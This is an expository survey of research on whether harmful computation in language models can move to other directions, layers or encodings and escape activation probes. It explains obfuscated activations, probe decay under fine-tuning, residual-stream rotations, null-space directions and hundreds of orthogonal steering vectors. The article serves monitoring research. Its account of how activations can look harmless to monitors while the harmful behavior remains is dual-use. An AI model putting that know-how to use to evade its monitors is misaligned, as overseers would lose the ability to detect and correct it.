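# Whether harmful computation can be relocated to different directions, layers or nonlinear encodings

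## What it means for a computation to move inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it computes many long lists of numbers. Researchers can often tell from these numbers whether a statement the model is processing is true, for example, or whether a request is dangerous. Some safety systems therefore use a small classifier to flag numbers that resemble those previously seen with harmful material. This approach assumes that harmful behavior produces a recognizable pattern in a known place in the model. That assumption fails if the computation can move, meaning that where or how the model represents it can change while the behavior stays the same.

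### Activations, directions and probes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. At every token position a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, give the update in a form that simplifies to

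h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ. The attention term brings in information from other token positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) term transforms the vector at each position separately. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one token position. A circuit is a subset of the network's components that is enough to produce a given behavior.

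An activation with d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) examines four models in which d ranges from 3,584 to 5,120. A direction is a unit vector in that space, and how far an activation extends along it may track a concept such as harmfulness. Barez and colleagues note that no operation in the residual stream singles out individual coordinates. A direction that tracks a concept can therefore point anywhere, and it usually combines many coordinates.

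A linear probe scores an activation x by a weighted sum of its coordinates plus an offset, w·x + b, where w and b are learned from labelled examples. In a toy model with two numbers per activation, a probe might have w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −1, with a positive score meaning "harmful". The activation (3, 1) scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 − 1 = 1.6, so the probe flags it as harmful. Moving the activation five units along (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to w, takes it to (7, −2). The score is still 4.2 − 1.6 − 1 = 1.6, because only movement along w changes it.

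The rest of the network also has such directions. Suppose the toy model's later layers produce a harmful output whenever the first coordinate exceeds 2, and don't use the second. Then (3, −2) leads to the same output as (3, 1), but its score is 1.8 − 1.6 − 1 = −0.8, so the probe raises no alarm. The second coordinate is this model's null space, the set of directions in which an activation can change without changing the output (in a real network, to first order only). The probe gave weight to the second coordinate because harmful and harmless training examples happened to differ along it.

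A latent-space monitor is a detector that reads a model's activations instead of its text. The simplest kind is a linear probe; a nonlinear probe can also use products, thresholds or other nonlinear functions of the coordinates. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how probing began as a diagnostic technique and became an active safety measure. Probes are attractive in practice because they use less compute than a second guard model and add little delay (Duan, 2026, *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*). Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, found that activations can look harmless to such monitors while the model still produces the harmful behavior, although evasion lowered performance on a complex task. These are called obfuscated activations.

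### Three cases that look alike from outside

At least three changes could make a monitor stop flagging a computation, and the absence of flags alone is not enough to identify which one occurred. The evidence for each comes from different experiments.

In the simplest case, the weights stay the same and the model reaches the same behavior through different activations, as the toy model did at (3, −2). Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, tested something close to this with steering vectors, which are vectors added to the activations to change a model's behavior. They took vectors for five harmless traits, such as formality and politeness, and added a random direction at right angles to each. The average difference in the strength of the trait in the output was 0.12 standard deviations in one model and 0.13 in the other,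 and anything under 0.2 is conventionally considered negligible. Their proof holds only to first order, and a random direction at right angles to the steering vector need not lie in the null space. The experiment therefore shows tolerance to one kind of change but does not show exact equivalence.

Training can also change how a model represents information by changing its weights. Suppose training rotates every activation in the toy model a quarter turn clockwise and adjusts the later layers so that the output stays the same. The activation (3, 1) becomes (1, −3), and the score from the old probe, called the fixed probe, falls from 1.6 to −2.8. A refitted probe, trained again on the rotated activations, would have weights (0.8, −0.6) and score the point at 1.6. Comparing the fixed and refitted probes is the basic test for relocation under training. If only the fixed probe fails, the information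 has moved. If both fail, the information is either gone or in a form that this class of probe cannot read.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports both outcomes. In one failure, even newly trained probes lost accuracy. In the other, probes decayed to near chance within 1,500 further training steps, and an affine map (a linear transformation plus a shift) restored them in all nine cases without new labels. Rotation alone accounted for about half of that drift, so the quarter turn oversimplifies what training does.

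How often an ordinary update breaks a fixed probe depends on the update and the concept. Duan trained linear probes for four safety-related concepts, froze them, and tested them on two models after routine changes. The tests measured AUC, the chance that a probe scores a harmful example above a harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC fell by 0.05 or more in 43% to 54% of tests after fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower data, and in about 1% to 3% after quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely. Refitting the probes recovered most of the lost AUC.

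Tsatsos found that fixed probes kept working after further training, in apparent conflict with Duan. Training turned the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUC on the main test changed by no more than 0.03. A turn of 30° would by itself leave cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation between the two classes along the old direction, and the models trained on another model's reasoning kept 88% to 98%. The conflict is smaller than it appears because Tsatsos trained on XSTest, a set of dangerous requests and innocent ones with the same alarming words, and Duan's probe for that set was the most robust of the four. It had large drops in 8% of tests, compared with 57% for the private information probe. None of these updates aimed at evasion, so the results show only the effects of incidental drift.

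In the remaining case, a concept disappears from one place but survives in another. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, built a small network that compresses sixteen features into four hidden numbers and then reconstructs them. Because there are more features than dimensions, the features must use overlapping directions, which is called superposition. The researchers trained the network to stop outputting one feature while they held the hidden representation fixed. The AUC of that output fell to 0.505. Restoring a single number, the output's offset, raised it to 0.815, because the signal was still present but below the threshold at which the output switches on. Holding the representation fixed guaranteed that the signal would survive. When the hidden representation could also change, restoring the offset had no effect and the score of a linear probe on the hidden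 numbers fell from 0.867 to 0.511, though more flexible probes still detected a remnant of the signal.

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tracked the same separation between output and internal representation over time. They trained small transformers on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models quickly stopped using the omitted rules in their output, but their internal representation of those rules stayed nearly intact, and they could still interpret an omitted rule when it appeared in the context. The representation began to decay only after orders of magnitude more training, so fine-tuning that at first only suppresses output can eventually change the representation too.

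In both experiments, the behavior stopped but the inner signal remained. A model that evades a monitor must do the opposite, suppressing the monitored signal while keeping the behavior. The experiments do show that one part of a network can still carry the signal for a concept when another part no longer acts on it.

### What a probe can read and what the model uses

In the toy example, the number that the later layers use was 3 both before and after the change. The change moved a correlate that the probe had picked up. The monitor failed even though the harmful computation had not moved.

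Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that researchers train the probe after the model, so nothing ties the probe's weights to how later layers use the same activation. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions between what probes can decode and what affects the answer, using an image model that counts objects. In the middle layers, swapping the activations at the object positions flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from those positions, but swapping the activations no longer affected the answer.

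Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether the features that a truthfulness probe relies on also affect the answers of Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google. They split the model's activations into 16,384 candidate features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. They then ranked the features by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how strongly they affected the model's true-or-false answer. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Removing features on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many they removed, while removing features that only the probe weighted flipped 6% and removing random ones flipped 1%. On statements not used for the ranking, the difference was smaller, at 12% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only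 ones. The probe-only features therefore do affect the answer, but much less than the probe's accuracy would suggest.

If a probe reads a signal that the model hardly uses, that signal can probably disappear with little effect on the model's performance, and its disappearance is weak evidence that anything else has moved. Signals that the model depends on are harder to remove.

### Recognizing, refusing and doing

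"Harmful computation" covers at least three activities: detecting that a request is harmful, refusing it, and carrying it out. Most of the results above concern detection, because Duan and Tsatsos's main probes read the activation at the end of a prompt, before the model has written anything.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished recognizing harm from refusing in three chat models. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. A few tokens later, at the end of the formatting that follows the instruction, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. The two directions were nearly perpendicular in Llama 2, with a cosine of about 0.1. The researchers then asked the models whether harmless requests could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed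 the answer from "No" to "Certainly", whereas pushing along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". After fine-tuning on 50 to 400 examples of compliance, the models accepted harmful requests, but their internal score for harmfulness hardly changed.

The harm signal separates from the refusal direction more cleanly in some settings than in others. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), directions refitted to exclude the refusal direction reached an average AUC of 0.60 under one method of extracting activations and 0.78 under another. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) traces recognition of harm to early layers and generation to late ones, with a sparse set of neurons at the end acting as a gate between answering and refusing.

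There is less research on the computation that generates harmful content. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each weight contributes to harmful answers, then set the most important ones to zero, except those that ordinary tasks need. The pruned models produced far less harmful content, even under attacks that normally defeat refusal, but could still detect harmful requests, explain the danger and refuse. A probe that detects whether a model recognizes harm could therefore keep working after the computation that generates harmful content has moved, or fail when that computation has not moved.

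### One region or many

This literature contains two competing views. On the first, the computation behind every harmful output must pass through one compact region of the network. Relocation is then unlikely to defeat a monitor placed there, because a computation that avoids the region no longer produces the harmful behavior. On the second, many regions can support the same output, so a monitor on one region can miss harmful computation in the others.

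Orgad and colleagues provide the best evidence that harmful computation is compact. They removed only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion. Removing weights they had found using one kind of harm, such as malware, also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical violence. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result in activation space, where probes for 55 kinds of harm gave 55 directions that together span a subspace of very few dimensions.

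By contrast, *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies several directions that each influence refusal independently. The findings of Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* fall in between. Different kinds of refusal had clearly different directions, but steering along any of them raised the refusal rate in almost the same way, as if they shared one control. Both studies examine refusal, so their findings may not apply to harmful computation.

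The pruning result doesn't settle the matter for monitors either. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that it shows the identified weights are necessary for harmful generation but not sufficient, since a model that keeps only those weights collapses. Fine-tuning the pruned model on harmful examples largely restored the behavior. They also found that harmful generation was spread over more layers than refusal. Most importantly, their evidence is about weights, while a monitor reads activations. A small set of weights can act on a wide range of activations, so a mechanism that is compact in the weights may still leave many activations from which the model can do the same harm.

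## What a model's outputs fix about its internal representation

Changing a model's weights can relocate its internal computation, altering every number in the residual stream, without changing its outputs at all. However, if two models give every possible next token the same probability after every text, then under a mild condition their last-layer activations differ only by a linear map, so a linear probe can be refitted to work on the new activations. Two models can show the same harmful behavior without having the same probabilities, and the guarantee of a linear relationship weakens quickly as their probabilities diverge.

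### Rotating the residual stream

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved the exact case as a step towards compressing models. Their proof uses an orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths, and whose transpose Qᵀ undoes it. Write each activation as a row of numbers h. Four changes to the weights give a second model in which every h has become hQ:

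- The embedding matrix, which turns tokens into the first activations, becomes W_embd Q.
- Each matrix through which an attention or MLP block reads from the residual stream becomes Qᵀ W_in.
- Each matrix through which a block writes to the stream becomes W_out Q, and any constant that the block adds rotates in the same way.
- The final matrix, which turns the last activation into a score for every token, becomes Qᵀ W_head.

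The rotation cancels wherever a block reads from the stream, because (hQ)(Qᵀ W_in) = h W_in. The block therefore does the same computation as before but writes the rotated result zQ. The stream then holds hQ + zQ = (h + z)Q, which is the old sum rotated. The rotation cancels again at the final matrix, so the token scores are identical.

Transformers normalize their activations between blocks. RMSNorm, a common method, divides an activation by its length. A rotation does not change the length, so applying it before or after the division gives the same result. Many models then multiply each coordinate by a learned scale, which would break the symmetry. *QuaRot* (2024), which uses the same rotations to store a model's numbers in four bits, first absorbs these scales into adjacent weight matrices. LayerNorm, another common method, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual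 Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this subtraction singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Ashkboos and colleagues move the subtraction into the preceding output matrices, which turns LayerNorm into RMSNorm without changing the model's output.

The toy model's quarter turn is a rotation of this kind. The table also includes a harmless example, (−2, 1). The later layers read the first coordinate before the turn. Once they are adjusted to compensate for the turn, they read the negative of the second coordinate.

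| | Harmful example | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| Activation before the turn | (3, 1) | (−2, 1) |
| Activation after the turn | (1, −3) | (1, 2) |
| Value the later layers read, before and after | 3 and 3 | −2 and −2 |
| Probe score before the turn | 1.6 | −1.4 |
| Fixed probe's score after the turn | −2.8 | 1.2 |
| Refitted probe's score after the turn | 1.6 | −1.4 |

The fixed probe now misclassifies both examples, while the refitted one gives the original scores. In a large model, a random rotation damages the fixed probe just as much. For d-dimensional activations, the cosine between the old and new harm directions is typically about 1/√d, or 0.016 when d = 4,096, so almost none of the separation between the classes remains along the old direction.

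Rotation has several weaknesses as a way of evading a monitor, though. It requires rewriting nearly every weight matrix, which no prompt can do. It also changes the activations for harmless text, so an operator who had saved activations for a few thousand ordinary tokens could notice the change and solve for Q without any harmful examples. The attention heads and MLP neurons inside each block receive the same numbers as before, so a probe that reads the neurons keeps working. An ordinary transformer also cannot apply an arbitrary rotation at one layer alone. To use a different rotation for each block, Ashkboos and colleagues had to insert an extra matrix into the residual path.

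### Equal outputs force a linear relation

At the last layer more than rotation is possible. Let f(x) be the final activation for an input text x, after normalization, and let g(y) be the vector of weights that the final matrix holds for token y. The token's score, or logit, is the dot product f(x)·g(y), and the model converts logits into probabilities by

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

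where the sum runs over all tokens y′. The probabilities depend on f and g only through these dot products. Replace f by Af, where A is any invertible matrix, and g by A⁻ᵀg, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A, transposed. Then

(Af)·(A⁻ᵀg) = fᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀg = f·g

and no probability changes. If A doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, for example, f = (3, 1) becomes (6, 0.5) and g = (1, 2) becomes (0.5, 4). The dot product is 5 both times.

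Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved the converse, that equal probabilities leave no other freedom. Suppose a second model, with f′ and g′, gives the same probabilities as the first. For any two tokens a and b, the ratio p(a|x)/p(b|x) is then the same in both models, and the sum in the denominator cancels out of it. Taking logarithms leaves

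(g(a) − g(b))·f(x) = (g′(a) − g′(b))·f′(x)

Every pair of tokens gives one such equation. If an activation has d numbers, we can stack the difference vectors for d pairs as the rows of two matrices, D for f and D′ for f′, so that D f(x) = D′ f′(x). If both matrices are invertible, f′(x) = D′⁻¹D f(x). The matrix D′⁻¹D does not depend on x, so a single linear map relates the two models' final activations on every text.

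The proof needs those matrices to be invertible, so it assumes a diversity condition that guarantees this. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) require the final activations, taken over all texts, to span all d dimensions, and the differences between token vectors to do the same. A model therefore needs at least d + 1 tokens. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) consider the condition easy for GPT-2 to satisfy, since GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and its activations have only thousands of dimensions.

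If a probe with weights w separates harmful from harmless activations in the last layer of the first model, a probe with weights A⁻ᵀw gives exactly the same scores in the second. A refitted linear probe can therefore still read any linearly readable concept in the last layer after changes to the model's weights that preserve every output probability.

However, not every type of probe still works after a change of coordinates. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, extended the result to affine maps and asked which families of probes work after every such change. Among families with a finite number of adjustable weights that combine linearly, only polynomials up to a fixed degree do, and linear probes are the simplest case. In their tests, quadratic probes with all terms kept their scores when carried over to new coordinates. Probes restricted to a few products of particular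 coordinates failed, although the representation still contained the information.

The same equation constrains a single model given two different prompts. If prompts x and x′ lead to identical next-token probabilities, then (g(a) − g(b))·(f(x) − f(x′)) = 0 for every pair of tokens a and b. Under the diversity condition, this implies f(x) = f(x′). An attacker who rewrites a prompt to change the final activation must therefore change at least some of the next-token probabilities at that position, though possibly only those of tokens the model would almost never choose.

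### The part of an activation that reaches the output

The diversity condition fails, for example, when activations have three numbers but all the token vectors have the same third coordinate. The third number then adds the same amount to every logit and has no effect on the probabilities. A second model could replace that number with its square, or with noise, and still produce the same text.

Marconato and colleagues extended the theorem to such cases, and to pairs of models whose activations differ in size. They project the final activations and the token-vector differences onto the subspaces that contribute to the dot products. Two models have the same distribution exactly when invertible linear maps relate these projected parts and preserve their dot products. The remaining parts can differ in any way, including nonlinearly. All equivalent models have the same number of contributing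 dimensions, which they call the effective complexity.

From this they derived the all-or-none theorem, which concerns texts followed by a query, such as "Is the text written in English?" A model represents the query linearly if an affine map takes the final activation for the text alone to the final activation for the text and query together, or at least to the part of it relevant to the possible replies. A linear probe on the text's final activation can then reproduce the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no". The theorem requires that the directions that distinguish the replies lie in the contributing part of the token vectors, and that the directions the affine map depends on lie in the contributing part of the activations. Then either every model with the same distribution represents the query linearly or none does. The diversity condition guarantees both requirements.

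The theorem implies that retraining cannot remove the last layer's linear representation of the answer to a query such as "Is this request harmful?" without changing at least one output probability. This answer is the model's own, which may differ from the human labels used to train a monitor. The theorem also does not cover signals outside the contributing subspace, so a probe that relies on such a signal can fail in an equivalent model even after refitting.

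In practice, models seem to vary much less than this freedom allows. The difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is often parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". If two models have the same output distributions, such parallelism in one is guaranteed in the other only within the contributing subspace. Yet Marconato and colleagues note that researchers keep finding it in plots of the dominant directions of whole representations, where large distortions outside that subspace would have hidden it. They suggest that these models may happen to satisfy the diversity condition, or that the training algorithm or architecture favors some equivalent models over others.

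### When the outputs are only close

Two separately trained models never have exactly equal distributions, so the practical value of these theorems depends on what happens when the distributions are only close. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each text, it averages log(p/p′) over tokens drawn from the first model, where p and p′ are the first and second models' probabilities for the token, and then it averages the results over texts. Ordinary language-model training in effect minimizes the KL divergence from the data to the model.

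Nielsen and colleagues proved in 2025 that a small KL divergence between two models' outputs guarantees almost nothing about the linear similarity of their representations. In their first model, the token vectors all have length ρ and point in different directions, and the model predicts the token whose vector is closest to the final activation. The second model is made by shuffling the vectors among the tokens and moving each token's cluster of activations along with its vector. Both models make the same predictions, but the clusters have different neighbors, and for a suitable shuffle no linear map takes the first model's activations to the second's. The neighbors affect only how each model divides the remaining probability among the other tokens. As ρ grows, that remainder shrinks towards zero, and so does the KL divergence, while the activations stay where they are.

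In a simulation, raising ρ from 3 to 18 lowered the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation never rose above 0.001. This correlation is 1 when a linear map relates two sets of activations and near 0 when they have no linear relation.

KL divergence weights each token by its probability, while the linear-identifiability proof uses the log-probabilities of both likely and unlikely tokens. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, the difference adds less than 0.00001 to the KL divergence, but the token's log-probabilities differ by 6.9.

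The researchers found a similar rearrangement in image classifiers with two-dimensional final activations, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. In one training run the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another between the automobiles and the horses. The test losses were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the canonical correlation between the two runs was only 0.55. This example is weaker than the theorem because the KL divergence between the two classifiers was not small, at about 1.1. Two dimensions also limit which clusters can be next to each other, a restriction that language models do not have.

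Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, restored a guarantee by measuring closeness differently. They first shift each model's logits so that they average zero over all tokens. The logit distance δ is then the root of the average squared difference between the two models' logit vectors, and it counts unlikely tokens as fully as likely ones. Their bound is

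mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − δ²/(dμ)

Here d is again the number of dimensions. The first model's logits occupy d directions, and μ is their variance along the direction in which they vary least. So if δ is small, the two models' final activations are nearly linear transformations of each other, unless the logits hardly vary in some direction. A companion theorem shows that if a linear probe can read a concept in one model, the error of the best linear probe in the other is at most a constant times δ².

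A KL divergence can still bound δ if no token's probability falls below some floor τ, since then δ² ≤ (4(ln τ)²/τ) × KL. For a language model the factor multiplying the KL divergence is enormous, about 1.7 trillion with a floor of one in a billion. Even a KL divergence of 0.0001 would then allow the logits of 50,000 tokens to differ by almost 60 on average. The floor itself already rules out differences that large, so the bound adds no information.

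The same paper tested the consequences using distillation, which trains a student model to copy a teacher's outputs. The most informative test used synthetic bird pictures from 33 classes, each with one of 33 attributes such as crest color. The teacher had learned both the class and the attribute, but the students were trained only on its class outputs.

| | Accuracy on bird class | Accuracy of a linear probe for the attribute |
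|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Students trained on logit differences | 0.92 | 0.72 to 0.75 |

The KL student matched the teacher's class accuracy, but a newly trained linear probe could barely read the attribute, which had been easy to read from the last layer. Random guessing would score about 0.03 on it. The experiment shows that a student can imitate a model's visible behavior well without preserving its internal concepts. It doesn't show that harmful behavior can persist when its own internal trace is lost, because identifying the bird did not require the attribute. The students also had only ten-dimensional final activations, and Nielsen and colleagues leave experiments on language models to future work.

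Some evidence from language models is more encouraging for monitoring. Lee and Kondor transferred safety monitors from Qwen-7B to Mistral-7B, which come from different companies, without any labels for Mistral-7B. They aligned only the activation directions that the probes read. The two models have different output distributions, so the exact theorem does not guarantee the similarity that the transfer relied on.

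### From the theorems to a monitor

Harmful behavior can stay essentially the same while the output distribution changes a lot. For example, two models might both write working malware but choose different variable names, explain the code in a different order or use different programming languages. Their token probabilities would differ even for likely tokens, so neither the exact theorem nor the logit-distance bound would constrain their activations much.

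The linear relation also depends on which texts are compared. Lee and Kondor's version of the theorem assumes that the final activations for those texts span the whole space. If two models agree only on requests for malware, and the final activations for those requests occupy 50 of 4,000 dimensions, the relation holds only within those 50. It does not cover the harmless requests that a probe must distinguish from the malware requests. An attacker who retrains a model and cares only about its harmful answers is therefore much less constrained than one who must preserve every output.

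Monitors also often read middle layers, while the theorems of Roeder, Marconato and Nielsen cover only the last one. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found much stronger linear correlations between the models' last layers than between three earlier ones. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) uses a toy network to explain part of the problem. Knowing all of the network's final activations, up to a rotation, determines only the effect of the MLP block below on inputs that actually occur. It doesn't determine how the block responds to other inputs or how many neurons it has. Two models that agree on a set of test prompts could therefore compute differently on a prompt outside the set.

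*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to middle layers. If models reach the best possible loss and have identifiable outputs, their middle-layer activations agree up to a rotation, reflection and shift, plus an error that depends on how much the later layers stretch or shrink small distances. If 1 + L bounds that distortion, the error is at most proportional to √(2L + L²). The square root grows quickly at first, reaching 0.14 for a distortion of 1% and 1.7 for a doubling of distances. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to test, but note that several common training techniques push networks towards small distortion.

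If a model's later layers preserved distances between activations, there would be little room to relocate harmful computation, because any sizable change in a middle-layer activation would show up in the output. But later layers don't preserve distances where activations can vary along a direction that has no effect on the output. In that case, the output doesn't determine where along that direction an activation lies.

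## How many directions in one model produce the same behavior

If a model's weights stay fixed and a monitor reads one middle layer, the model's chance of evading the monitor depends on how many activations at that layer lead to the same behavior. Researchers usually study this by adding steering vectors. Their counts range from one direction to more than 800, partly because they define "the same behavior" differently. Some compare one trait of the text, such as politeness, while others compare later activations or the scores of all possible next tokens.

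### Hundreds of orthogonal steering vectors

The largest count comes from Jacob G-W's 2024 blog post *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, which studied Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small chat model with 2,048 numbers in each activation. The experiment began with a vector θ₀ that made the model answer in Python code when added at layer 8. θ₀ came from MELBO, a method used here to search for a fixed-length vector that changes the layer-16 activations as much as possible.

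Jacob G-W then searched for other vectors with the same effect. Let z(θ) be the layer-16 activation, averaged over token positions, when θ is added at layer 8. The search adjusted θ by gradient descent to minimize

‖z(θ) − z(θ₀)‖

on a single prompt. After every step it removed from θ any component along θ₀ or along the vectors it had already found, so each new vector was at right angles to all the earlier ones.

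A 2,048-dimensional space can contain at most 2,048 mutually orthogonal vectors. The search produced 1,558 before the new vectors began to shrink towards zero. Jacob G-W judged them by reading the model's answers to a request it normally refuses. Most vectors up to the late 800s produced code, usually in Python. Number 893 produced JavaScript, and number 894 produced a partial refusal followed by pseudocode. From about number 1,032 most vectors no longer produced code, and from about 1,300 most answers were refusals. The method also found roughly 800 vectors for each of two other behaviors, answering like an alien and posing science problems.

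The search optimized for agreement at layer 16, so that agreement is not an independent finding. Two vectors that produce identical layer-16 activations at every position must also lead to the same output. But the search did not guarantee that so many orthogonal solutions would exist, or that vectors fitted to one prompt would work on others, as they did. A reader of the post tested the vectors on a question about feeding a cat. Unlike random vectors, different code vectors produced layer-16 activations that pointed in nearly the same direction, though the match was weaker for vectors found late in the search.

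The experiment relocates the cause of the behavior at layer 8, but the difference largely disappears by layer 16. A probe that reads layer 8 along θ₀ would therefore register no contribution from any of the orthogonal vectors, while a probe at layer 16 would read nearly the same activation whichever vector was added. The vectors were added from outside and had to be longer than θ₀ (about 20 instead of 7), and the experiment does not show that a prompt could produce the same activations.

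### How much of one direction 800 vectors can share

Several readers suggested that the model has a single "true" code direction, and that each of the 800 vectors contains some of it plus a large irrelevant part. Geometry limits how much of that direction the vectors can all contain.

Let d be the true direction and u₁, …, uₙ the steering vectors, all scaled to length 1. The cosine between d and uᵢ is the dot product d·uᵢ, which is also the component of d along uᵢ. Because the uᵢ are at right angles to each other, Pythagoras' theorem implies that the squares of these components add up to no more than the squared length of d:

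(d·u₁)² + … + (d·uₙ)² ≤ 1

If every cosine is at least c, the left side is at least nc², so

n ≤ 1/c²

The diagonal of a cube reaches this limit in three dimensions, with a cosine of 1/√3, or 0.58, to each of three edges. For n = 800, c can be at most 0.035, which is an angle of about 88°. Some of the vectors could be closer to d than that, but only if others were further away.

This bound corrected an early reply to the post, which had assumed that a great many orthogonal vectors could each have a cosine of 0.3 with d. The strict limit at 0.3 is 11. Another reader derived a looser version for vectors that are only nearly orthogonal. If no two of them have a cosine above ε, and ε is less than c², then

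n ≤ 2(1 − c²)/(c² − ε) + 1

With c = 0.3 and ε = 0.01, this allows at most 23 vectors. Once ε exceeds c², the maximum can grow exponentially with the dimension, but that case does not apply here because the search kept the vectors orthogonal up to rounding error.

A cosine of 0.035 is barely more than chance. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.022, and about one random direction in 18 has a cosine of at least 0.035 with d. If such a small component along d were enough to make the model write code, about one in 18 random vectors of the same length should do so too. Random vectors as long as ordinary steering vectors usually do little more than rephrase the output, but the orthogonal code vectors were longer, so a fair test would need random vectors of that length.

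The bound allows for a true direction, but it means that at least some of the 800 vectors consist almost entirely of other components, and that the model must write code despite them.

### Averages and rescaled averages

Averaging the vectors tests the single-direction account more directly. An average has about the same component along d as a typical vector, while the irrelevant parts partly cancel. If only the component along d mattered, an average should work at least as well as a typical vector. But the average of the first two vectors produced code only some of the time, the average of the first three produced an answer without code, and the average of the first 20 produced a plain refusal.

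One reader pointed out that averaging also shortens the vectors. The average of n orthogonal vectors of equal length is shorter than each of them by a factor of √n. Averaging more than eight vectors of length 20 therefore gives a vector shorter than 7, and the individual vectors also fail at that length. When Jacob G-W multiplied the averages by √n to restore their length, the averages produced code again. The other behaviors were less consistent. Rescaled averages of the science-problem vectors sometimes produced science problems and sometimes something else.

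The failure of the plain averages is evidence against a purely linear effect along one direction. The rescaled averages cast doubt on the idea that the model has hundreds of separate mechanisms for writing code, including one reader's proposal that each vector represents a single token common in code, which the model then writes code around. In a rescaled average of nine or more vectors, each one contributes a length below 7, which is too little to work alone. If such an average still produces code, the vectors must reinforce each other.

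A quadratic effect would fit these results better. Suppose the model writes code when the squared length of the added vector, within an 800-dimensional subspace, exceeds about 200. Each vector of length 20 has a squared length of 400, so it works. The average of two vectors has a squared length of 200, which is about the threshold. The average of three has 133 and the average of 20 has 20, so both fail. Rescaling any of these averages to length 20 restores its squared length to 400. This toy model would have to give extra weight to θ₀, which works at a length of 7. It also implies that subtracting a vector has the same effect as adding it, which would be easy to check.

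Another reply explains why curvature matters. Let s be any smooth score of how code-like the output is. Adding a small vector θ to an activation changes s by approximately ∇s·θ, where ∇s is the gradient, the direction in which s rises fastest. To first order, then, only one direction at each activation affects a given score. If hundreds of orthogonal vectors all work, either each has a very small component along the gradient, or the vectors are large enough for the curvature of the later layers to matter.

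To separate these possibilities, one could start the search from a direct estimate of d, such as the average difference between activations for code and for prose. If a single direction were responsible and the estimate were accurate, vectors orthogonal to the estimate would contain none of that direction, so the search should find few that work.

### The null-space argument

The code experiment replaced one steering vector with others. Venkatesh and Kurapath studied a different kind of freedom, which is how much one can add to a steering vector without changing its effect. Let o(h) be the list of logits that the model produces from an activation h, with one logit for each of V tokens. The Jacobian J is a table of V rows and d columns, where d is now the number of dimensions, and its entries are the rates at which each logit changes with each number in h. For a steering vector v and a small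 strength α,

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

A vector v₀ lies in the null space of J if Jv₀ = 0. If v₀ is nonzero, then J(v + βv₀) = Jv for every number β, so infinitely many steering vectors have the same first-order effect. Collecting more outputs from the same activation cannot distinguish them to first order.

The argument is valid, but it requires J to have a nonzero null space. Because V is much larger than d, J can have rank d, and its null space would then contain only the zero vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that in practice J responds strongly to far fewer than d dimensions.

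As evidence, they collected activations for 200 prompts and counted the dimensions along which these varied appreciably. Llama-3.1-8B had 57 to 63 such dimensions out of 4,096, depending on the layer, and Qwen2.5-3B had 116 to 139 out of 2,048. They treated the rest as having no effect on the output. By their formula, the rest make up more than 98% of Llama's dimensions and more than 93% of Qwen's, but the paper lists about 94% for Llama and 86% to 88% for Qwen.

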